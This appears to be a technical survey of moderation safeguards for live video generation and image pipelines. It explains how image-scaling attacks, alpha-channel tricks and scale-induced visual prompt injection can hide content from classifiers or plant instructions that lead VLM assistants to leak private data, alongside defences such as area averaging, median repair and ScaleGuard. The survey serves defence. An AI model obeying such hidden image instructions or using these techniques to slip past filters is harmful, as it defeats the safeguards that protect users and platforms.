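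The researchers compared safeguards on 374 streams from unsafe requests and 225 from harmless ones. The unsafe requests covered pornography, violence, disturbing imagery and harmful sequential action. The table gives the average exposure on the unsafe streams and the average number of frames each safeguard had to check on a harmless one.

| Safeguard | Harmful frames shown, of 81 | Frames checked per harmless stream |
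|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0 |
| Image moderator, 2 frames per second | 12.10 | 11.0 |
| Image moderator, 16 frames per second | 9.36 | 80.3 |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 80.1 |
| Video model on chunks chosen by a cheap score | 2.35 | 5.3 |
| Video model on random chunks | 37.20 | 4.8 |

At 16 frames per second, the image moderator checked every frame, but viewers still saw an average of 9.36 harmful frames. They saw some of these because the moderator inspected each chunk after releasing it. Holding each chunk until the check was complete reduced the average to 7.27. Viewers saw the rest because the moderator failed to recognise the harm in individual frames.

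Some of that harm lay in the order of events. When sequential action began immediately, the image moderator at this rate let through 6.58 of 15.69 harmful frames, while the video model, which processed each chunk as a short clip, let through 0.86. But order is not the only reason for the image moderator's misses. It let through 4.82 of 68.77 harmful frames when pornography began immediately, and about 28 of 60 when it began partway through. Each of these groups had only 36 to 56 streams.

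The video model had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers used it, along with four image-based measures, to decide which frames were harmful. They also asked 50 people to label chunks from the same streams, and the ranking was the same with the human labels. By those labels, viewers of 70 complete streams would have seen 48.6 harmful frames without a safeguard, 1.2 with the video model on every chunk and 3.1 with the low-compute score.

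### What a checking budget buys

A small program computes the fast score from the generator's internal state, before the generator turns that state into pictures. The program takes 1.8 milliseconds per chunk, while the video model takes 322. The score isn't accurate enough for the final decision, so the system uses it only to choose which chunks the video model should check, and holds those chunks back until the check is done.

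With this division of work, a false alarm from the lightweight score triggers one extra check and does not interrupt the viewer, so the operator can set the score's threshold low. When Cao, Ding and colleagues let the lightweight score stop streams alone, it interrupted 4.4% of the harmless ones and left an exposure of 6.61 frames. When the video model made the decision, the system interrupted 0.4% of the harmless streams, or one stream.

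An operator can reduce exposure by checking more frames, but the gains shrink quickly. Checking about 5 frames per harmless stream left 2.35 harmful frames, checking 10 left 1.49, and checking 20 left 1.06. Checking 40 left 0.91, the same as running the video model on every chunk, which checks twice as many frames. Choosing the chunks well matters most when few frames are checked. At about 5 frames, choosing at random left 37.20 harmful frames instead of 2.35.

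The lightweight score reduced the number of frames checked on harmless streams to a fifteenth, but it reduced the video model's average running time only from 1.85 to 0.56 seconds per stream, probably because most of the test streams were unsafe and triggered many checks. On a service with mostly harmless traffic, the reduction in running time should be closer to fifteenfold.

Even so, checking every chunk adds only about 17% to the generation time. The researchers' system took about 1.87 seconds to generate a chunk, and each check takes 322 milliseconds. Over a long stream, the reduced exposure to harmful frames may justify the extra time. When the researchers tripled the length to 21 chunks, running the video model on every chunk left 2.09 harmful frames, while using the lightweight score with a similarly small budget left 8.78.

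The lightweight score also did worse on material unlike its training data. The unsafe requests in the main test explicitly named the harm, and a filter on the written request alone would have stopped 366 of the 374. The other eight produced nothing harmful, so the filter would have reduced exposure to zero. The researchers then tried 509 requests that named no harm, including 130 innocent ones on risky subjects such as an amateur boxing match. The text filter blocked only about a fifth of them. Without a safeguard, viewers would have seen an average of 7.91 harmful frames. The lightweight score with the video model left 3.26, while an image moderator that checked 2 frames per second left 2.08 but used about twice as many frames. According to the researchers, when a generator produces harm that nobody asked for, a single frame usually shows it, so an image moderator is well suited to detecting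 it.

The low-compute score was also slow to react when a user changed the request partway through a stream. After a change to an unsafe request, it left 6.63 of 10.93 harmful frames in the stream, while running the video model on every chunk left 1.48. The generator's internal state still held the harmless opening, so the pictures changed before the score did. This is a serious weakness for live products, which let users redirect a scene as they watch.

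Versions of the low-compute score that ignored frame order within a chunk did about as well as those that used it, probably because a chunk lasts only three quarters of a second. The video model and the human participants also judged one chunk at a time, so the study's exposure figures probably undercount harm that becomes clear only over several seconds, such as the drugging.

All the streaming generators the researchers tested belong to one family. The safeguard worked about as well on a second system in that family, LongLive, where it reduced exposure from 50.99 frames to 2.40. Nobody yet knows how well it would work on generators of a different design.

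### Runway's live moderation

In *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026), the video generator company Runway describes how it intends to moderate live streams. It first checks the user's request and any uploaded pictures. While the generated video is playing, the company sends frames to a moderation model and stops the stream if the model finds a problem. Finally, the company checks the whole video before the user can download or share it.

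The review takes less than half a second on average, and McDowell writes that a viewer may see prohibited content for less than a second before the stream stops. In Runway's tests, the check on inputs blocked the most problematic content, but borderline requests sometimes led to "glimpses" of prohibited material, such as nudity. At 16 frames per second, half a second is 8 frames, which is close to the exposure that the image moderator left in the study by Cao and Ding's team. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Runway's is a delay for harm that the model catches, while the study's average also includes harm that the moderator missed.

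The actual delay also depends on how often Runway sends a frame, which the company has not published. If it sends one every Δ seconds and the review takes r seconds, harm that the model recognises at once can stay on screen for up to Δ + r seconds. With one frame per second and a half-second review, the maximum is 1.5 seconds. Keeping it to one second or less would take at least two frames per second.

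Runway could avoid this kind of exposure by delaying the stream until each review is complete, as the researchers' system does for the chunks it checks. But viewers would then wait about half a second longer for the first picture and for every response to a new instruction, which would work against Runway's aim of making video appear almost instantly.

Runway also hasn't said whether its model, CoPE-B from a company called Zentropi, evaluates frames one at a time or in sequence. The model outputs yes or no to whether content breaks a written policy. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, a technical description of the version that accepts pictures, lists both images and video as possible inputs, but its worked example uses a single image. If Runway also sends single images, its live check can't take the order of frames into account and would miss the drugging no matter how many frames it sent.

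CoPE-B's accuracy on pictures is also uncertain. Zentropi published results only for text, where the model found 98% of sexual content but only 56% of violent content. It notes that no public benchmark yet covers the model's work on images. The model could find more or less than 56% of violent pictures.

McDowell recognises that a frame can look fine alone but be a problem in the context of the whole video, and gives this as the reason for the final check. If that check processes the frames in order, it could catch a drugging before anyone shares the clip, but the person who watched the live stream would already have seen it.

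## Why can an image look different after it is shrunk?

Even a filter that checks every frame in order usually receives a smaller copy of each one. Shrinking always removes detail, and some ways of shrinking also add false detail. For example, a surface covered in rows of alternating black and white pixels looks grey from a normal viewing distance. If a program halves one of these rows by keeping every second pixel, the row becomes solid black or solid white, depending on which pixel the program starts with.

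This is *aliasing*, the false or missing detail that appears when a program samples a signal too sparsely. To capture a repeating pattern, a program needs at least two samples per repeat. The row repeats every two pixels, so keeping every second pixel gives only one sample per repeat. A program can avoid aliasing by averaging each pair of pixels, a kind of smoothing called *anti-aliasing*, which produces the grey that people see.

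### How much of the picture each method uses

Quiring, Klein and colleagues, in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), describe all the common ways of shrinking an image as weighted averaging. For a single row of pixels, the brightness of new pixel p is

d(p) = Σ w(i − g(p)) · s(i),

where s(i) is the brightness of old pixel i and g(p) is the point in the old row that corresponds to the new pixel. The function w, called the *kernel*, sets how much each old pixel counts according to its distance from that point. The weights add up to 1.

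Two numbers determine how many of the old pixels count at all. One is the scaling ratio β, the old length divided by the new length. The other is the kernel width σ, the number of old pixels that the kernel spans. From one new pixel to the next, the kernel moves β old pixels along, so if it is narrower than β it skips some of them. In two dimensions, the share of old pixels that the method uses is at most

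r = (σ/β)²,

or all of them if σ is at least β.

When a pipeline shrinks an image from 1,120 by 1,120 pixels to 224 by 224, each side becomes one-fifth as long, so each new pixel replaces a block of 25 old ones.

| Method | Kernel width | Pixels used |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 in 25 |
| Bilinear, fixed width | 2 | up to 4 in 25 |
| Bicubic, fixed width | 4 | up to 16 in 25 |
| Area averaging | 5 | 25 in 25 |

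Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one pixel from each block of 25 and discards the rest. Bilinear scaling blends the closest pixels, and bicubic scaling blends a larger group along a smoother curve. The figures for bilinear and bicubic scaling are upper limits, because a pixel at the edge of the kernel has zero weight. Area averaging gives all 25 pixels the same weight.

The choice of method affects ordinary pictures too. Suppose the large picture contains a black vertical line, one pixel wide, on a white background. Nearest-neighbour scaling has a one-in-five chance of keeping the line, and if it does, the line comes out five times as thick relative to the picture. Area averaging always keeps the line, but as a pale grey one with a fifth of the original contrast. Small lettering consists of such lines, so nearest-neighbour scaling can break letters into fragments and area averaging can fade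 them.

No method can preserve detail that the smaller picture has no room for. *MM-OptBench* (2026) tested how well three vision-language models set up optimisation problems from pictures and text. Mild shrinking did no harm, as their average accuracy was 16.1% at full size and 16.8% when each side was four fifths as long. At one fifth of the length, the same ratio as in the example, accuracy fell to 2.4%. Moderation tasks may depend less on fine detail than these problems do, but a filter that has to read small text is likely to lose accuracy in a similar way. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) points out that high-resolution models lose detail in the same way once a picture exceeds their token budget.

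Shrinking can also hide flaws that people would notice. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) added blur and noise to full-size pictures and measured how often a model's answer followed the picture. The changes hardly affected three models that resize everything to 224 or 336 pixels. When the same blur was applied after resizing, the models followed the picture only 34% to 37% of the time at the strongest setting. Blurring the original uploads may therefore be a poor way to test a filter, because shrinking removes most of the difference between the blurred and sharp versions.

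### Deliberate mismatches

If a scaling method ignores most of the pixels, someone can make an image that shows one thing at full size and another after scaling. Researchers call this an *image-scaling attack*. Lohn credits the discovery to Qixue Xiao and colleagues, who described it in 2017. Xiao and a partly different team published a fuller study in 2019. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues traced the cause to kernels that are too narrow for the scaling ratio. Their analysis also lets a developer check any scaling method for the weakness by calculating the share of pixels it uses.

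Lohn's report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, describes two kinds of harm. A human reviewer may see a harmless image while the machine receives a malicious one, or people may see forbidden content while the machine receives something harmless. The second is the greater threat to moderation, though Lohn's example of it is sympathetic, since dissidents could use the technique to get images past automated censors.

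### Scaling that weighs every pixel

The most direct defence is a shrinking method that takes every pixel into account. Lohn tested this on 1,000 manipulated images, each made from two ordinary photographs, one visible to people and one hidden for the machine. With the default settings of TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, the classifier InceptionV3 named the visible picture only 0.2% of the time and the hidden one 86.6% of the time. With anti-aliasing switched on, it named the visible picture 82.1% of the time and the hidden one 0.3%, about the rate expected by chance.

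Anti-aliasing slightly lowered accuracy on unmodified images, from 86.9% to 85.0% for InceptionV3 and from 71.3% to 69.0% for a second classifier, VGG16. Lohn attributes the loss to blurring. Anti-aliasing can also make shrinking large images orders of magnitude slower. This matters most for a service that uses a very small classifier, where shrinking is a bigger share of the total work.

Quiring and colleagues designed two new attacks against area averaging to test whether an attacker who knows about this defence can get around it. Both changed the classifier's output every time, but only by overwriting so much of the original that the second picture was always visible. This helps moderators, because an uploader who wants people to see a harmful picture would have to spoil it to get it past the filter.

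The team also asked 36 people to look at manipulated images made for several image libraries. For the bilinear and bicubic methods in Pillow, a common Python library, they always noticed the second picture. Pillow widens its kernel as the scaling ratio grows, so the kernel covers the whole block and overlaps with its neighbours. For OpenCV and TensorFlow, which used fixed kernels, they missed most manipulations once the ratio exceeded 5.

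With area averaging, the manipulated pixels still contribute a little to the shrunken image. These traces were too weak to make the classifier produce the answer the attacker wanted, but they sometimes caused it to misclassify the image.

### Which libraries smooth by default

An operator may already have this protection, depending on which library it uses. In 2020, Lohn listed TensorFlow and OpenCV as vulnerable by default and scikit-image as protected. PyTorch's standard image tools were safer because they used Pillow, but an alternative version used the faster OpenCV and was vulnerable. Pillow was generally safe, except for its nearest-neighbour method, which still copied single pixels.

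These defaults date from 2020 and may have changed in newer versions, but libraries still differ. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025), a report from the security company Trail of Bits, notes that Pillow, PyTorch, OpenCV and TensorFlow implement the same scaling methods with different anti-aliasing. Some current models use anti-aliasing by default. In *Loud and Clear* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about documents, the model's existing image processor uses bicubic scaling with anti-aliasing.

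"Bicubic" can mean a fixed kernel in one library and a widening one in another, so an operator can't rely on a method's name. The operator has to check the setting in the installed version, or shrink a fine black-and-white checkerboard and see whether it comes out an even grey. Switching methods can also affect a classifier trained on images shrunk differently, so the operator should measure its accuracy again and reset the threshold if necessary.

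### Repairing the pixels that count

An operator who can't change the scaling method can repair the image before shrinking it. Quiring and colleagues proposed a way to do this that works with any scaling method. A program finds the pixels that the scaling step will use and replaces each with the median (the middle value) of the pixels around it, leaving out any neighbors that the scaling step will also use. An attacker who has changed only the pixels used in scaling can no longer control the result, because the program discards them.

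The team tested the repair on manipulated images that had fooled both the classifier and human viewers. After the repair, none of them produced the attacker's answer. The classifier also returned to its original answer on at least 99.6% of them, which area averaging doesn't guarantee. On unmodified images, it kept the same answer 98.9% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the library and method.

A faster version picks a random neighbour instead of computing the median. It also stopped every attack, but it made the image noisier, and the classifier's answer stayed the same for only 89% to 98% of unmodified images. Changed answers on up to 11% of images would be hard to accept in a filter that handles millions of harmless pictures.

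Both versions took far less time than running the classifier, VGG19, on the image. They also resisted attackers who knew about them. To defeat the median, an attacker had to rewrite about 40% of the pixels around each repaired one, and even changing 20% left obvious marks.

### Detecting manipulated images

Prevention gives the classifier the right picture but doesn't alert the operator to the attempted deception. In their 2023 work on detection, Quiring and colleagues explain that a platform can use that information to find the uploader or scan an existing collection. Detection also suits an operator who has bought a closed system and can't change how it shrinks images.

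One way to detect a manipulated image is to shrink it with the pipeline's own method, enlarge the result to the original size and compare it with the original. An ordinary photograph will be blurred but recognisable, while a manipulated one will have become a different picture. Another way is *frequency analysis*, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The altered pixels lie on a regular grid, which produces sharp peaks at particular frequencies.

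*Decamouflage* combines these two approaches with a third, which replaces each small group of pixels with its darkest value to bring out anything hidden among them. The system flags an image when most of the checks mark it as manipulated. Its thresholds were set on one collection of photographs and tested on another, with 1,000 harmless and 1,000 manipulated images. With thresholds set from harmless images alone, the system was 99.8% accurate, missing 0.2% of the manipulated images and wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an ordinary desktop computer, the individual checks took between 3 and 174 milliseconds per image.

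The developers also ran the manipulated images that the system had missed through three commercial image-recognition services, and most no longer produced the answer the attacker wanted. This makes the misses less worrying, though the developers looked at only a handful of examples in detail.

In 2023, Quiring and colleagues repeated the comparison more broadly. They used 585 manipulated images for each of seven combinations of library and scaling method, along with 585 harmless ones. They set the thresholds on half of the images, aiming for 1% false alarms, and tested them on the other half. In one experiment the attacker replaced the whole picture that the classifier receives, and in another only a small patch of it.

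| Check | Accuracy, whole picture | Accuracy, small patch |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency peaks, by position | 100% | 81.0% |
| Frequency peaks, by strength | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Comparison with a median-repaired copy | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Shrinking and enlarging | 98.5% | 49.7% |
| Comparison patch by patch | 96.5% | 76.4% |
| *Decamouflage*'s frequency check | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The test sets were half manipulated and half harmless, so a check that flagged nothing would score 50%. *Decamouflage*'s frequency check did no better, although the paper reported 98.9%. The check counts peaks anywhere in an image, and ordinary photographs can have several, for example from a car's radiator grille. The newer frequency checks avoid this by looking only where the pipeline's scaling step would leave peaks, which the operator can calculate from the image's sizes before and after scaling.

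The checks detected small patches less well than their accuracy suggests. An accuracy of 89.8% with about 1% false alarms means that the best check caught roughly 81% of the manipulated images. The patch-by-patch comparison caught only about 54%. The best check's accuracy also varied with the content of the patch, rising to 93.0% for a black circle, which was slightly larger than the original black square, and falling to 78.8% for a multicoloured one. These results matter to moderators because a hateful symbol or a short caption can take up just as little space.

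No check in the table raised false alarms on more than 1.2% of harmless images. In the whole-picture test, the shrinking-and-enlarging check wrongly flagged about 0.5% of harmless images, or 5,000 in a million. A platform can shrink flagged pictures again with a slower method that uses every pixel, then run the classifier on the new copy instead of blocking them.

The ranking of the checks changes when attackers know about them. Such attackers can mask the frequency peaks, which in the tests reduced the accuracy of the check by position to 62% or less, though the pictures lost some brightness and contrast. Quiring and colleagues consider the comparison methods much harder to evade. For shrinking and enlarging, they base this on how enlarging works and did not test it with an attack. Enlarging uses every pixel of the small picture, usually several times, so whatever the classifier would receive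 also shows up in the enlarged copy. The researchers recommend using both kinds of check together, alongside prevention.

### When the classifier is attacked too

All these tests assume that the attacker wants to replace one picture with another. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, object that an attacker may need only the small changes used in an adversarial example, which are harder to notice at full size if the scaling step ignores most pixels.

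The team tested five defences against this combination: the median repair, the random repair and the three checks from *Decamouflage*. Only the random repair remained effective. The checks detect large differences between an image and its processed copy, which a small disturbance doesn't produce. The median repair is robust when an attacker has to move the middle value a long way, as is normally the case, because that means rewriting many pixels, but moving it slightly takes far fewer changes.

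The median repair still helped. Under the same limits on effort and visible change, one attack succeeded on 90% of images when the scaling step was unprotected, 67% when the median repair was in place, and 53% when it targeted the classifier alone, with no scaling step. The repair therefore removed most of the advantage the attacker gained from scaling, but the classifier itself remained weak.

The random repair works because, averaged over many random choices, it gives every pixel in the neighbourhood the same weight. Area averaging, the simplest defence, does the same. Gao and colleagues conclude that operators should use scaling methods that are robust by design instead of add-on repairs. They acknowledge that this is harder for a system already in service, because a new method can cause compatibility problems, reduce performance or even require retraining.

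Quiring and colleagues left this attack out of their 2023 tests because, unlike an ordinary image-scaling attack, it depends on the particular classifier and takes many attempts. That is a fair reason to limit a study, but it doesn't show that the median repair can withstand the attack. How much the attack matters to a platform depends partly on how often an uploader can submit slightly different versions of an image and learn the filter's decision. For an operator who is free to choose, the attack is a reason to prefer area averaging to repair.

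### Defences for vision-language models

Averaging fails against a newer kind of manipulation. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied generated scenes with writing built into their texture. A vision-language model doesn't report the writing when the image is full size but does when the image is greatly shrunk. The writing is a coarse pattern spread over the whole scene, so averaging preserves it even though it uses every pixel.

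The researchers tried several general-purpose defences on 100 such images, shrinking each from 512 to 64 pixels a side. The mismatch occurred in 68% of cases without a defence, and in 67% to 69% with area averaging, median filtering, blurring or JPEG compression followed by area averaging. It also occurred in 68% of cases when they masked random parts of the image and took a majority vote over five tries.

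Their own defence, ScaleGuard, compares the full-size image with nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three scaling methods each. It rejects the image if text that is absent at full size appears consistently in the smaller copies. On 70 new manipulated images, ScaleGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and it rejected none of 70 matching harmless images. After the attacker had one round to adapt to the defence, ScaleGuard still reduced the rate from 42.5% to 15.0% on a set of 40 images.

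These are useful gains, but the evidence is limited. With no false alarms on 70 harmless images, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 4%. Under stricter judging of the answers, attack success rates were much lower (15.7% without the defence and 5.7% with it), and the result against the adapting attacker was no longer statistically significant. ScaleGuard also needs ten views of every image, which would add about three quarters of a second at the speed of NVIDIA's Nemotron moderator.

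ScaleGuard looks for text that appears only in the small copies. Moderators usually worry about the opposite problem, where harm visible at full size disappears when the picture shrinks. The same principle could help if the operator compared the classifier's results at several sizes and sent pictures with conflicting results to a person. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, and ordinary small text would probably cause many conflicting results because it disappears from every small copy.

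A larger model input may protect better than any of these checks. In the main experiment, on 300 images and four commercial models, the mismatch occurred in 58.75% of cases at 64 pixels a side, 17.68% at 128, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. Many current models take inputs larger than 336 pixels, but a pipeline that first makes tiny thumbnails to save money would lose this protection.

### Showing people the model's copy

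Trail of Bits found this mismatch in several deployed AI products, which processed a shrunken image that differed in meaning from the one their users saw. The company was investigating hidden instructions to AI assistants, which can lead an assistant to leak private data. Google, whose products were among those tested, acknowledged the research but said the danger arises when a user turns off safeguards, not in the default configuration. Google's response addresses what an assistant may do with a hidden instruction, but not the difference between the displayed image and the processed one, which is what matters for moderation.

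Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the dimensions of uploads rather than shrink images. If a product has to transform an image, it should always show the user a preview of what the model receives, including in command-line tools and programming interfaces. The company also says that text inside an image should never cause an AI assistant to take a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

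The company also warns against relying on a search for the least vulnerable scaling method. This doesn't conflict with the advice of Gao and colleagues, because the two address different risks. A method that uses every pixel closes the gap caused by ignoring pixels, and an operator has little reason not to use one. But it does nothing about coarse patterns like those in Zhao's study, or about small print that fades when it shrinks.

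A photo platform can hardly refuse every picture larger than its classifier's input, since that would exclude almost anything taken with a phone. The advice about previews is easier to adopt, but the platform should show them to its own reviewers instead of the uploader. Showing them to uploaders would do little for moderation, because an uploader who wants to evade the filter would learn from them. Reviewers handling a complaint or an appeal could compare the classifier's copy with the displayed image and tell whether the classifier misjudged the picture or received a different one.

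## How do decoding, colour conversion and transparency change a picture?

Two programs can produce different pictures from the same file even before shrinking it. A compressed image file is a set of instructions for computing a grid of pixels, and programs carry out those instructions differently. Most of the resulting differences are too small to notice, but a few, especially those involving transparency, can change what the picture shows.

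### Decoding a JPEG

JPEG, the usual format for photographs, saves space by discarding detail that people hardly notice. An encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values. The eye is less sensitive to colour than to brightness, so the encoder usually keeps only one pair of colour values for every square of four pixels. It then cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 values, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a coarser scale.

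A decoder reverses the encoding. It reads the strength of each wave pattern, adds the patterns together to rebuild the blocks, enlarges the colour data to full size and converts the result to red, green and blue.

Adding up the patterns involves cosines, which a computer can only approximate. JPEG and several video standards require only a result within a set distance of the ideal one, as Sullivan (2005) explains in *Accuracy specification for implementation of integer-output IDCT*, a document for the standards group MPEG. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that this step also takes up most of the decoding work, so some libraries use a faster, less exact version. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) notes that TensorFlow's default was the fast version on some systems and the accurate one on others.

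Libraries also enlarge the colour values differently. A simple decoder repeats each value across its four pixels, while others blend it with its neighbours.

Beneš, Hofer and Böhme (2022), in *Know Your Library*, measured the combined effect in 14 versions of libjpeg, a library that many programs use to read JPEGs. With default settings, the versions produced three different outputs from the same colour files, and with other settings they produced up to six. For greyscale pictures, all the default outputs were identical, which suggests that colour handling is the main cause of the differences.

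Of 1,000 colour photographs, 990 differed in at least one pixel between the oldest and newest versions. The median difference was about 49 decibels on a standard scale of picture quality, equivalent to a typical error of 255/10^(49/20), or 0.9, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. In one photograph in twenty, the error exceeded 2.7, which Beneš and colleagues consider large enough to become visible.

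An operator can introduce such differences just by updating a library or moving to another server. The developers of libjpeg-turbo, a faster offshoot of libjpeg, do not promise output identical to newer libjpeg versions in every case, according to documentation kept with the Chromium browser's code. Speed is a common reason to switch. Iglovikov and Kosarevsky (2026), in *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders*, compared 12 decoders and found that the three fastest read a mix of camera originals and social-media copies about 1.4 times as fast as Pillow. They advise users to check first that a decoder returns the colour format they expect. Nine of the 12 failed to return an ordinary three-colour picture from a valid JPEG with four colour channels.

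### Colour conversion and resizing libraries

Many video chips and hardware decoders keep brightness and colour separate after decoding. *SysNoise* (2023), a study of differences between the systems on which developers train a model and those on which they run it, describes one format that does this, NV12. For every square of four pixels, NV12 stores four brightness values and one pair of colour values. At 8 bits per value, that is 12 bits per pixel, half of what full red, green and blue values need. The classifier usually takes red, green and blue values as input, so the pipeline has to convert the picture back, and fine colour detail may come out slightly different.

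Libraries can also use different formulas for this conversion. *MLModelScope* (2020) found that Pillow and OpenCV gave inconsistent results, particularly at the edges of objects, where a classifier gets much of its information.

OpenCV also loads colours in the order blue, green, red, while most other tools use red, green, blue. If a developer forgets to convert the order, the classifier receives a picture with red and blue swapped, so blood looks blue. The swap changes the picture much more than a rounding error does, but it affects every upload, so a routine accuracy test should reveal it. *ML-EXray* (2021) tested this mistake and three others: the wrong resizing function, the wrong numerical scale and a rotated picture. The wrong resizing function alone changed accuracy by 1 to 3%.

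Resizing libraries disagree partly because of the anti-aliasing settings discussed earlier, and rounding is another cause. When Wang, Li and colleagues shrank a synthetic picture of 6 by 6 pixels with nearest-neighbour scaling, Pillow produced a solid black square and OpenCV a solid white one, because the two libraries rounded the sampling positions differently and so picked different pixels. The effect is much smaller on real photographs, which rarely contain such patterns.

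### ImageNet-S and *SysNoise*

Two studies measured how much these accidental differences affect a classifier. In 2021, Wang, Li and colleagues built ImageNet-S, a version of the ImageNet photo collection decoded with three libraries and resized in six ways. They tested 13 image classifiers on it, changing one step at a time.

Switching between Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg as the decoder changed accuracy by at most 0.04 percentage points. Accuracy was 0.7 to 2.0 points higher with a fourth decoder, NVIDIA's DALI, than with the other three. The choice of resizing method changed the same model's accuracy by up to 2.0 points.

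The gap was larger for some models that the researchers trained themselves. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures shrunk with Pillow's bilinear method classified 76.6% of test pictures correctly when the test used the same method. It scored 75.3% with OpenCV's bilinear method and 72.1% with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour method.

*SysNoise*, by some of the same researchers two years later, covered 26 image classifiers, as well as language models and models that locate objects or label every pixel of a street scene. The researchers trained each classifier with one set of tools, then changed the decoder, the resizing method or the colour conversion. They also changed some of the arithmetic inside the model, such as its numerical precision. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, for five of the classifiers. The figures for decoders and resizing are averages over several alternatives,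 with the figure for the worst resizing method in brackets.

| Classifier | Original accuracy | Decoder | Resizing | Colour conversion | All changes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.4% | 0.4 | 4.0 (9.3) | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| MobileNetV2-0.5 | 64.9% | 2.0 | 2.0 (3.1) | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 1.0 | 0.8 (1.7) | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.4% | 0.3 | 0.5 (0.9) | 0.2 | 2.3 |
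| Swin-Base | 83.5% | 0.1 | 0.2 (1.3) | 1.0 | 3.6 |

Larger models generally lost less. MCUNet, a tiny model designed for microcontrollers, lost the most. Swin-Base, a transformer, was almost unaffected by the decoder but more sensitive to colour conversion than the older designs.

The last column overstates the effect of preprocessing because it includes the changes inside the model. The study's most striking result, a fall of 10.7 points from 37.4 for a model that locates objects, overstates it for the same reason. Changing the decoder lowered that model's score by only 0.02 points, colour conversion by 0.1 and resizing by 1.1 on average. For the models that label street scenes, all three preprocessing changes together made almost no difference.

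These losses in accuracy can understate the number of changed verdicts, because verdicts that become correct offset some of those that become wrong. In a moderation filter, the verdicts most likely to change are for pictures that score close to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.45, a slight difference in decoding could move a score from 0.46 to 0.44 and let a picture through, but it is very unlikely to do the same for a picture that scored 0.95.

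The simplest remedy is to use the same libraries and settings in training, testing and service. Where that isn't possible, both studies recommend *mix training*, in which the developer picks a decoder or resizing method at random for each training step. The ResNet-50 trained only on Pillow's bilinear method scored 4.5 points lower with the worst resizing method than with the best. Mix training reduced this gap to 0.7 points and lowered the model's best score by only 0.1. More general methods were unreliable. With one that adjusts the model while it is in use, changing the decoder lowered ResNet-50's score by 4.8 points instead of 1.0.

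### Newer models

Later work suggests that newer models are still sensitive to how a picture has been processed. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 vision encoders. They trained a simple classifier to guess from an encoder's output how the original picture had been processed. For some encoders, it identified which of six levels of JPEG compression had been used more than 80% of the time. Encoders trained to match pictures with text, such as CLIP, kept the clearest traces of processing, and many vision-language models use encoders of this kind.

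The traces could also affect how the encoders recognised a picture's subject. When Ramos and colleagues arranged their data so that pictures of the wrong category had been processed in the same way as the test picture, the encoders tended to match pictures by processing instead of by subject. The researchers acknowledge that this setup was artificial. A similar situation could arise in moderation if, for example, most of the harmful training pictures came from one app that compresses heavily.

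The number of resizing steps matters too. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, shows that halving a picture twice generally gives a different result from shrinking it to a quarter in one step. In a test on 50 pictures, reducing them from 2,047 to 255 pixels in up to five steps changed some of a classifier's answers, though the test did not measure whether the answers got worse. A pipeline that shrinks a thumbnail for the classifier may therefore produce a different result from one that shrinks the original directly.

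Some vision-language models cut pictures into tiles, and the number of tiles changes in jumps. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) explains that a small change in a picture's size can therefore alter how the model divides it, as well as the pixels themselves.

None of these studies tested a moderation filter, so they can't show how many moderation decisions depend on the choice of library. The effect is probably negligible for a large model and a picture whose score is far from the threshold. A person would nearly always describe the outputs of two ordinary decoders in the same words, but this is not true of transparent pictures.

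### Transparency

The opacity α that the alpha channel stores for a pixel runs from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). To display the pixel, a browser blends its stored colour C with the background B:

P = αC + (1 − α)B,

where P is the colour that appears on the screen. The browser does this separately for red, green and blue.

A black pixel with an opacity of 0.2 has a stored colour of 0. On a white page with a background of 255, it appears as 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 255 = 204, a light grey. On a dark page with a background of 20, it appears as 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 20 = 16. A filter that drops the alpha channel reads 0 in both cases.

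Lettering in this colour would differ from the white page by 51 levels, enough for most people to read it. On the dark page it would differ by only 4 levels and be almost invisible. If the stored pixels around the letters are white, the filter receives solid black letters on white, a difference of 255 levels.

Flattening the picture onto a background before scoring it is closer to what a browser does, but no single flattened copy can match every page. When the background changes from B₁ to B₂, the displayed pixel changes by (1 − α)(B₂ − B₁). For the pixel in the example, that is 0.8 × 235, or 188 levels. Only a fully opaque pixel looks the same on every background. A black logo on a transparent background is clear on a white page but nearly invisible in dark mode, and the reverse is true of a white logo.

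Video players also differ in the background they put behind transparent video. According to *Can You Trust What You See?* (Yi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), VLC and QuickTime use black, while YouTube and Google Drive use grey. Some apps use more than one background. Vimeo, for example, plays video on black but makes its thumbnails on white.

An operator can cover most cases by flattening each transparent picture twice, onto the lightest and darkest backgrounds that the platform uses, and keeping the higher score. On a plain grey background, the difference between two neighbouring pixels changes linearly as the background gets lighter, so two pixels that contrast on a shade in between will contrast at least as much in one of the two copies. This doesn't guarantee the same verdict as on the shade in between, because a classifier scores the whole picture. The method also doesn't cover stickers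 that users place over a photograph. Only pictures that contain transparency need the second check.

Most of Sightengine's models drop the alpha channel to catch faint content. In the example, this turns faint grey lettering into solid black, which is easier for a classifier to recognise. Dropping the channel also works without knowing the colour of the page.

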